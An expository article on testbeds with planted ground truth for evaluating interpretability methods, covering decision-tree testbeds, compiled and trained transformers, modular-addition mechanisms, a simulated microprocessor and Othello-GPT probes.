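# Testbeds with planted ground truth for measuring knowledge extraction from models

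## What a planted testbed is and how one is put together

Developers choose a neural network's architecture, data and training procedure. Training on examples then sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned, and mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the model's internal computation.

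A planted testbed is used to test methods for extracting knowledge from models. Investigators put a structure they have chosen, called the planted ground truth, into the training data or the network. An analyst, either a person or an AI agent, then studies the model and states what the model has learned, and the investigators compare that statement with the planted ground truth.

### Microscope AI

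Much of the interest in such checks comes from microscope AI. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, was the idea's best-known advocate, though he credits the name to Nick Cammarata. Evan Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Olah called pretty accurate. The plan is to train a model to predict a body of data, study its insides with interpretability tools, and let people act on what they find. The model itself never acts in the world. Olah compared this with Google Translate, which gives its users translations. A microscope would instead give them the knowledge of language that the system must have in order to translate.

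Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a two-step procedure. Developers first train a predictive model, using transparency tools to verify that it only predicts and does not search for ways to reach goals of its own. They then use the tools to understand what the model learned about the data, and people base their decisions on that understanding. Hubinger thought that training strong predictors would be competitive with other routes to advanced AI, but he left open how much effort it would take to extract what they had learned. Olah was more doubtful and expected systems that act for themselves to usually outcompete microscopes.

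*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several existing small versions of the idea. One project extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Another analysed an image model to find previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins immune cells make.

Extracting knowledge from a model is most useful when nobody already knows the answer, but then the analyst has no known answer to check a finding against. A grandmaster can test a chess concept in play, although a concept that wins games may still not be the one the program uses. For a claim about cells or markets, there may be no such test for years. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) note in *Tracr* that the programs transformers learn are usually unknown, so it is unclear whether an interpretation succeeded.

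A wrong interpretation can also fit everything the analyst has seen. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. One neuron responds to these sentences. It might represent "doctor" or "male", and more sentences of the same kind cannot show which. With natural data, the analyst may never notice the ambiguity. An investigator who generates the data can write sentences about female doctors, or about men who are not doctors, to tell the two apart.

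Olah's team was already playing a game of this sort in 2019. One researcher altered an image network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then had to work out what had been changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

### The parts of a testbed

A testbed consists of a planted structure, training data that encode it, the trained model, an analyst with some tools, and a score. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built one called *Pando* in which each part is easy to see.

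This testbed's planted structure is a decision tree, a short chain of tests on named fields. For example, the tree might determine whether to buy a car using between one and four of ten facts, such as its price and colour. The model is a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, trained further on 100,000 examples that pair the ten values with the tree's answer. About 1,000 sentence templates vary the wording so that the model cannot rely on surface format. Another language model, GPT-5.1, acts as the analyst. It receives ten inputs with the trained model's answers and, in some runs, the output of one interpretability tool on the same inputs, then writes down the rule it infers the model follows. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to ninety further inputs, and the score is the share of its predictions that match the trained model's answers.

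Other testbeds have the same parts but plant the rules of a game, the laws of a simulated world, a grammar or a set of false facts about baking.

Training takes the most resources, and some evaluations of explanation methods skip it by writing the classifier by hand as a list of rules. The right answer is then certain, but *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that such a classifier has no learned internals, so it can only test methods that work from inputs and outputs. Lindner and colleagues instead built a compiler that translates a human-readable program directly into the weights of a working network, whose internals are then known exactly. They concede that the resulting networks are not necessarily realistic, and claim only that training could in principle have produced them. Testing how tools perform on learned knowledge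 therefore still requires training a model.

### What the analyst looks at

Most of these models are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and a small network then processes each position separately. Every component reads the vector at its position and adds its result to it. Lindner and colleagues describe this running total, called the residual stream, as a kind of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

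Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. An analyst with white-box access can read both the weights and the activations, but one with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

The simplest white-box tool is the linear probe. The analyst chooses a quantity, such as whether the car is red, runs the model on many inputs, and records the activation vector *h* at some layer for each one. The analyst then fits a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for red cars and negative for the others. If the probe also sorts new inputs correctly, the activations carry the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can only find a concept that somebody already thought to label, and that it detects a correlation, so it may succeed on information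 that the model never uses.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. The analyst changes the activations, for example by moving *h* along *w* until the probe's reading flips from "not red" to "red", and lets the model finish its computation. If the model's decision depends on colour, the answer should change as the analyst's hypothesis predicts. If the answer does not change, either the decision does not depend on colour or the analyst has changed the wrong activations.

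A sparse autoencoder removes the need for labels chosen in advance. It is a separate small network that takes the activation vector *h* and rewrites it as a longer vector *f*, nearly all of whose entries are zero, from which it must rebuild *h*. In a basic version

*f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Df* + *c*,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the rebuilding error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small while it charges a penalty for the size of the entries of *f*. Each column of *D* then acts as an entry in a dictionary of features, and the analyst names a feature by looking at the inputs that switch it on. The dictionary depends on the text used to build it. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat conversations, failed to carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

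### Where a testbed can fail

An analyst can describe a model correctly and still be marked wrong, because the model may not have learned the planted rule. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each on or off, and the planted rule is "yes when A is on". If A and B agree in every training example, a model that has learned "yes when B is on" makes no mistakes in training or on validation examples from the same source. But it is wrong whenever A and B differ, which is in half of the eight possible combinations. An analyst who correctly reports that this model uses B is marked wrong.

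Before testing the analyst, investigators therefore have to check that the model follows the planted rule, using inputs on which similar rules would give different answers. Zhong and colleagues kept only models with more than 95% accuracy on validation examples. That threshold suits their trees because each test splits the inputs roughly in half. The deepest trees have sixteen endpoints that each receive about 6% of the inputs, so a model that got one endpoint wrong would score about 94% and be excluded. But the threshold would not exclude a model that missed an exception applying to 2% of cases.

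A model that answers every input correctly may still use a computation very different from the rule the investigators wrote. In that case, the rule describes the task but not the model's mechanism. Zhong and colleagues are careful not to claim that their models contain decision trees.

A tool can also fail to read a rule that the model has learned. The clearest evidence comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), which studied model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known trait. The team gave small language models one of three harmless traits (false beliefs about baking cakes, a taste for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts) and used seven training methods to instill each one. They then tuned the training until the variants showed their trait about equally often, nearly all of them within six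 percentage points of a reference variant. Even so, the success of the tools for reading the models' internals varied a great deal with the training method. These tools included the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of its main results.

A tool's failure to find anything does not show that the model knows nothing. When a tool does find the planted trait, it may have succeeded because the training method made the trait easy to find.

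The score can also mislead by rewarding guesses or prior knowledge. If the correct answer is yes for seven of the eight inputs, an analyst who always answers yes scores 87.5% without any evidence. Zhong and colleagues guard against this by keeping the split between the two answers between 40/60 and 60/40 in every tree. Prior knowledge is harder to control for. An analyst who has read a physics textbook can "discover" Newton's laws in a model of falling bodies using little evidence from the model.

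The usual defence is blinding, which hides the planted answer from the analyst until the analyst has committed to a finding. For two of their tools, Szablewski and colleagues gave the tool's output to one language model, the investigator, which proposed what the trait might be. A second model, the judge, was given the trait and graded the proposal. For two other tools, they skipped the investigator and measured how strongly words related to the trait showed up in the output. This second procedure is an easier test, because it checks only whether the signal is present for someone who already knows what to look for.

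### Why every testbed needs a black-box baseline

Three on/off inputs have eight possible combinations. A yes/no rule assigns one of two answers to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose an investigator picks one at random, trains a model to follow it perfectly, and asks an analyst to find it. The analyst trains probes, intervenes on activations, builds a sparse autoencoder, and reports the correct rule. This would seem to show that the tools work.

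Anybody could have had the same answer by asking the model eight questions. Each new answer rules out half of the remaining candidates.

| Questions answered | Rules still possible | Expected score over all eight inputs, guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 50% |
| 2 | 64 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 75% |
| 6 | 4 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 100% |

The right-hand column is also a reason to score analysts only on inputs they have not seen. An analyst who remembers four answers and flips a coin for the others gets 75% on average over all eight inputs without understanding anything.

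Now suppose the planted rule is "yes when exactly one of A and B is on", so that C is irrelevant. A probe for C will probably still succeed, because C is part of the model's input. If interventions on C hit the right activations, the answer never changes, and the analyst concludes that the rule ignores C. The analyst can then identify the rule with four questions, one for each combination of A and B with C off. Without the interventions, the same four answers are consistent with sixteen rules, and an analyst who treats all of them as equally likely can only guess the answers for the four inputs with C on.

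A tool's uplift is the analyst's score with the tool minus the same analyst's score without it, given answers to the same questions. Here it is 100% minus 50% on the unseen inputs, or 50 percentage points. If the analyst may ask all eight questions, the uplift is zero, even though the model and the tool are unchanged. An uplift figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of questions allowed.

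The analyst's habits matter too. Of the sixteen rules left after four questions, only one ignores C. An analyst who likes simple rules will pick that one and be right without a tool. This habit helps because investigators tend to plant simple rules. An analyst who learns that the rule depends on a single input has only six candidates left and never needs more than three questions. Listing every such advantage and subtracting it would be hopeless, but running the same analyst twice accounts for them all, because the analyst brings the same habits and hunches to both runs.

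Real testbeds have too many possible inputs for an analyst to try them all. Ten on/off fields already give 1,024 inputs, and ten questions cover less than 1% of them. A black-box analyst can still make informed guesses, because planted rules are simple compared with all possible rules. Measuring how much this helps requires running a baseline. Szablewski and colleagues ran one by showing their blinded investigator ordinary samples of each model's text. It learned almost nothing about most variants. It did moderately well on some of the submarine models, those trained on generated documents that indirectly convey the habit, and the team dropped these from its main results.

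Sharkey and colleagues report the criticism that interpretability research has left out baselines that use no interpretability and has judged its tools only against one another, though they add that a tool may be worth having alongside a stronger black-box method. When Zhong and colleagues gave every analyst the same ten answered questions, the best white-box tools, which trace a decision back to the input fields that influenced it, added 3 to 5 percentage points on models that gave no explanation of their decisions or a misleading one. On models trained to explain their rule truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. A study without that comparison could have credited its tools with extracting knowledge that asking the models would also have revealed.

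## The task's rules and the network's own mechanism as two kinds of true answer

Questioning a model can reveal the rule it follows without revealing how it computes its answers. Suppose researchers train a network to add hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 10 + 3 gives 1. The rule is *c* = (*a* + *b*) mod 12, where "mod 12" means the remainder after dividing by 12. The network could produce the same answers by storing all 144 of them in a table or by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles.

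The task-level truth is the rule or process that generated the training data, and the mechanism-level truth is the computation the network carries out to produce its outputs. Researchers who generate their own data know the task-level truth from the start, but they know the mechanism-level truth only if they build it into the network or reconstruct it afterwards. For example, researchers agree on the rules of the board game Othello but disagree about the computation inside Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the game.

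Users of microscope AI mostly want to learn the task's rules, such as how cells or markets work. Predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs requires knowing the network's own mechanism, since networks that give the same outputs on the training data can give different outputs elsewhere.

### Writing the mechanism into the network

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to write it. Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues, produces transformers from programs written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One type of instruction changes the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns it into one of the small networks that process positions one by one. Another type chooses, for each position, which positions to look at and averages their values, and Tracr turns it into an attention head.

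The running example in the Tracr paper computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the program marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so an investigator can check whether a tool has found the right directions.

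Trained networks are much less tidy, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The example above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy after squeezing, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The original stored each number's target position as a list with one slot per position, while the squeezed network seemed to store it as a single number. This happened even though the training penalised differences between the two networks' layer outputs. The program therefore still described the task but was no longer an exact description of the network.

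In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new transformers to carry out a chosen computation. Their method relies on the interchange intervention, in which the investigator runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces one component's activations with those from another input, the source. The investigator can do the same with a variable in a written program. On the base "aa", the program that computes the fraction of x's gives 0 at the second position. Replacing its marks with those from the source "xa", which are 1 and 0, changes the answer to 1/2. A network that implements the program should also answer 1/2 when the investigator copies the matching component's activations from its run on "xa" into its run on "aa".

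Interchange intervention training makes this a training objective. With *H* for the program, *N* for the network, *b* and *s* for the base and source, and *V* for a variable of the program, training minimises

Σ Loss( IntInv(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*), IntInv(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*)) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs, IntInv is the output after the swap, and Π(*V*) is the set of components that the investigators assigned to *V*.

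This objective involves no interventions on components that have no variable assigned to them. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the rule 3*x* + 2 and a network whose output is the sum of three nodes. The node assigned to the rule computes 3*x* + 2, and two spare nodes compute *x* and −*x*. The spare nodes cancel, so the output is always correct. Replacing the assigned node's value on input *b* with its value on input *s* gives 3*s* + 2, as the rule predicts. But making the same swap only in the node that computes *x* shifts the output by *s* − *b*. The spare nodes therefore take part in the computation, although they are labeled as having no role in it.

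The strict variant adds a second term,

Σ Loss( *y*_b, IntInv(*N*, *b*, *s*, *U*) ),

where *U* is a component with no assigned variable and *y*_b is the correct answer for the base. Swapping a spare node now costs the network a penalty whenever the answer changes, so training pushes it to stop affecting the output. A third term, the ordinary loss on unmodified inputs, keeps the network accurate. In their tests, networks trained without the strict term often changed their answers when the team swapped components outside the planted circuit. Networks trained with it rarely did.

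InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 of them based on RASP programs. We can still only be as sure of a planted circuit as we are of the interventions behind it. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but they accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true.

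### How circuit-discovery methods scored

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a computation. Circuit-discovery methods score each connection by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. On a planted network, investigators can measure how often a connection inside the circuit outranks one outside it. This measure, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing.

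Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their networks. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which finds connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each intervention from gradients (how fast the output changes as an activation changes). It did not significantly beat a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps.

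The planting may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them until every intervention gave the right result. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them, and ordinary networks may not have this problem. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on tiny networks with one task each will not succeed on the best language models. That argument holds only if the planting does not cause the failure.

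The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks and five models. Only one of the models, a small transformer trained in the style of InterpBench, has a planted circuit. Its task is indirect object identification, such as completing "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a pen to" with "Ann".

The other four are ordinary language models whose true circuits nobody knows. For these, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness. They keep a proposed circuit *C*, replace the activations in the rest of the network with those from a contrasting input, and compute

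*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *m* is the gap between the model's scores for the two competing answers, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If *f* is 1, the circuit alone reproduces the full model's gap. The distance measure averages |1 − *f*| over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The table compares some of the methods on the same task.

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, no planted circuit: distance (lower is better) |
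|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swapping each connection and measuring the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Swapping each connection directly performed best on GPT-2 Small but worse than chance on the planted circuit, so failing on the planted circuit did not predict failing on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing one connection at a time can miss joint effects. The benchmark has only one planted network, so the results don't show whether the planting, this particular network or the change of metric caused the reversal.

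The benchmark's other track tests how well methods find a concept inside a model, and it has no planted answers. Mueller and colleagues write down an algorithm that the model might use and test whether interventions agree with it. For two-digit addition, they guessed that models have a variable for carrying the one. Every method performed at chance on Gemma-2 2B. The methods may have missed the variable, or the model may add numbers in some other way. Testing the methods on a model with a planted carry variable could show which explanation is right. The finding that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons comes from the same track, so it also depends on guessed algorithms.

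### Two ways to add on a circle

Without a planted mechanism, investigators have to work out what the network does, and a simple task does not make this easy. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition modulo the prime number *p* = 59. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found a solution to this kind of task that places each number *a* on a circle, at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* for some whole number *k*. The network then adds the angles with the identities

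cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,
sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

To score a candidate answer *c*, the network multiplies cos *w*(*a* + *b*) by cos *wc* and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) by sin *wc*, then adds the products to get cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). This is 1 when *c* is the correct sum and less than 1 for every other candidate. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It requires the network to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which attention makes possible.

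Networks with constant attention learned something else. They average the two points, and the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · ( cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) ).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices, as in a pizza. The score for a candidate *c* becomes |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which the network can compute with absolute values instead of products. This pizza algorithm is weak when the two inputs lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

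The learned vectors form circles in both types of network, so their shape does not distinguish clocks from pizzas. To tell them apart, Zhong, Liu and colleagues used the extra factor in the pizza formula, which makes the score of the correct answer depend on *a* − *b*. After reducing the constant-attention network to a single circle, they found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%. An analyst who knew only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a decent fit to a noisy network.

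The network also used several circles at once, which raised its accuracy from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because the errors differ from circle to circle. Three more circles were visible in the number vectors but played no significant part in the predictions. An analyst could easily have included them in an account of the mechanism by mistake.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because it is the only one in that range that appears both in the list 3, 10, 17 and so on and in the list 10, 23, 36 and so on.

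A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors for a network to use. McCracken and colleagues found that each neuron instead responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each circle rules out some answers, and the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their proofs assume that each neuron follows a single wave, and they checked this assumption in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

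The two accounts are compatible. The shared algorithm fits both kinds of network, but the distinction between clock and pizza also predicts that pizza networks will be least certain about numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

A similar dispute arose over group composition, in which a network must work out the combined effect of two operations, such as two reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which generalises adding angles. Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that they use cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that move the first item to third place. Enough overlapping cosets identify a single reordering. Both teams knew the task's exact rule, but knowing it did not settle which account was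 right. McCracken and colleagues favour the coset account, and their own groups of nearby numbers generalise cosets.

### Nested brackets and the limits of inspecting one part

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied networks that continue strings from Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. "[()]" is a valid string and "([)]" is not. They limited how deeply the brackets could nest. Choosing the right closing bracket requires knowing which opening bracket is the latest one still unclosed. The usual method is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attend to exactly this latest unclosed bracket, as if the network kept a stack.

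Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer does not need such a pattern. They assumed that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under some technical conditions, the network then predicts perfectly at any length if the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel in the second layer. In "[()", the two round brackets cancel, leaving only the square bracket. Even a network that pays equal attention to every position can work this way, and the networks of this kind that they trained exceeded 99% accuracy. They also proved that two transformers with different behaviour can share any one weight matrix, so inspecting that matrix cannot tell them apart.

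Ordinary training also produced this variety. Across two-layer networks trained from 40 random starting points, attention patterns differed from one another by 2.20 on average, on a measure where purely random patterns differ by 2.85. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. An attention map from one of them would be little evidence of how the others process brackets.

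Among networks trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, those in which matching brackets failed to cancel did worse on strings of 400 to 500. Adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved them. The cancellation depends on several parts of the network together and does not show up in an attention map. Wen and colleagues say that their result does not contradict work that reconstructs whole circuits.

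### Known machines as test objects

Engineers have documented the mechanism of a computer chip down to the transistor, so researchers don't need to plant it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, in the Atari game console. They recorded the simulated chip as it started up three games and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

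They first disabled transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some others stopped only one game, but these carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none was directly related to it. A statistical method for finding which regions influence which correctly linked the registers to the accumulator (the register that holds results of arithmetic), but in one game it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method reduced all the activity to a few signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory.

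Jonas and Kording compared these findings with the description a student of computer architecture would know, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and changes its registers or memory accordingly. None of the methods led to that description. Jonas and Kording judged this themselves, already knowing the answer, and did not use a numerical score. They also recorded the chip only as it started up, and they concede that disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation.

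Their chip also had no gradients, so many current interpretability methods could not run on it. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the whole Atari console in software that has gradients. They rewrote each memory read as a sum over all memory cells, with weight 1 on the requested cell and 0 on the others, so that the cell responsible can be found from the gradient. For a yes/no decision, the program uses the exact result when it runs forward and a smooth curve when it computes gradients. On all 64 games, memory and screen exactly matched those of the reference emulator. They also found an error in the reference emulator that made one game differ from run to run even with a fixed random seed.

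Maier and colleagues tried their console on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number that gradients cannot pass through. An analyst who trusted this gradient would conclude that the joystick does not affect the screen. After Maier and colleagues added a smooth substitute for the position, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon, with the correct sign. They knew where to make this repair, but an analyst studying an unfamiliar system would not. They describe the console as a foundation and not yet a benchmark, and they have not ranked any attribution methods on it or studied a trained player.

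### Does a network have one correct description?

Clocks, pizzas and bracket networks show that one task can have many mechanisms. One network can also have several correct descriptions. Suppose a network has two on/off inputs, A and B. One unit adds them up to 0, 1 or 2, and the next layer outputs yes if the unit is above 0. One analyst says the network counts the inputs that are on and checks whether there is at least one. Another says it computes "A or B". If the unit's value is swapped between any two inputs, both descriptions predict the same answer. A probe could distinguish 1 from 2, but nothing later in the network uses the difference. If the investigators' program used "or", a grader who compared wording would mark the first analyst wrong.

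A fairer test would accept any description that correctly predicts the results of a stated set of interventions. The choice of interventions matters, since the InterpBench circuits hold up better under swaps than when components are set to zero. The level of detail also matters. InterpBench grades analysts on attention heads and the small networks between them, so it would give the "count" and "or" descriptions the same score. Planted decision trees avoid this problem because the score depends only on whether the analyst predicts the model's answers.

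## Board games with known rules

Researchers who train a network on the moves of a board game know the rules and the position after every move, so they can check what an analyst extracts from the network against the true board. Much of this work uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with four discs on the central squares, and black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

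### A network that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional hidden state, to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares has its own token, which starts as a random vector, so the network has to learn even that C4 is next to B4. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability, and knowing strategy doesn't help.

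In games it had not seen, the network's most likely move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without the games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was 0.02% on test games that it could not have memorised.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong for more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, were wrong for only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, but did about as badly as the linear probes on the random network.

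To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a partial game, chose one disc, and aimed for the board *B′* that differs from the real one only in that disc's colour. They changed the activation vector *x* at the latest move step by step,

*x′* = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*)/∂*x*,

where *p* is the probe, *L* is the gap between its reading and *B′*, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier information that the first edit leaves unchanged. If *N* moves are legal on *B′*, the network's *N* most likely moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted the wrong moves included and the right moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors when they left the activations alone and 0.12 when they edited them. On a further 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced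 the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned a memorised response to those boards.

Li and colleagues used the same edits to find which squares matter for a prediction. They changed each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the network's chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. A second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, also relied on many other squares, which would be expected if it had learned something about good play. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player might guess the first network's goal from the important squares alone, but they did not test this with players.

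### Why linear probes failed on colour

A nonlinear probe can do some computing itself, so it might have computed the board state when the network had not, a concern described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved this concern in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

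| Method | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state for that square and move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The reason is a short piece of algebra. For a disc on some square, let *r* be +1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let *s* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour *c*, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

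*c* = *s* · *r*.

The sign *s* flips with each move. A disc that nobody touches keeps its colour, but it switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn.

Suppose the activations hold *r* and *s* along separate directions. A linear probe for colour can then only compute a score α*r* + β*s* + γ and classify a disc as black when the score is positive. Black discs occur when *r* = *s* = 1 or *r* = *s* = −1, with scores α + β + γ and −α − β + γ. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2γ, must be positive. White discs occur when *r* and *s* differ, with scores α − β + γ and −α + β + γ. Neither can be positive, so their sum, which is also 2γ, cannot be positive. These requirements contradict each other, so no choice of α, β and γ classifies every disc correctly.

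The best linear rule gets three of the four cases right. Standard probe training does not find even that rule when the four cases are equally common, because the training loss is then lowest when the probe gives black and white equal probability. This predicts how accurate linear probes should be. Li and colleagues report that about 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses between black and white for the rest would be right for 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of squares. The linear probes for black and white scored between 75% and 80%.

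A nonlinear probe can compute the product *s* · *r*. For values of ±1, the product equals |*s* + *r*| − 1, and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could therefore have been doing the multiplication themselves, so the worry was right on this point.

The network does not need colour to predict legal moves, because swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. It could still have made colour easy to read by storing *c* along its own direction. Nanda and colleagues remark that "mine" and "yours" look perfectly sensible in hindsight, and the episode shows the risk of looking only for the structure one expects.

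Linear directions also make editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as much as gradient edits did. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

Researchers could also trace part of the model's computation. Some attention heads attend only to the mover's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. After the first layer's attention, a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy, which makes sense because a square that has been played never becomes empty again. Another set of probes identified which discs had just been flipped.

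When a player passes in Othello, the other colour moves twice in a row, and the move list does not mark the pass. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), an Othello model's predicted move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% of those following a pass.

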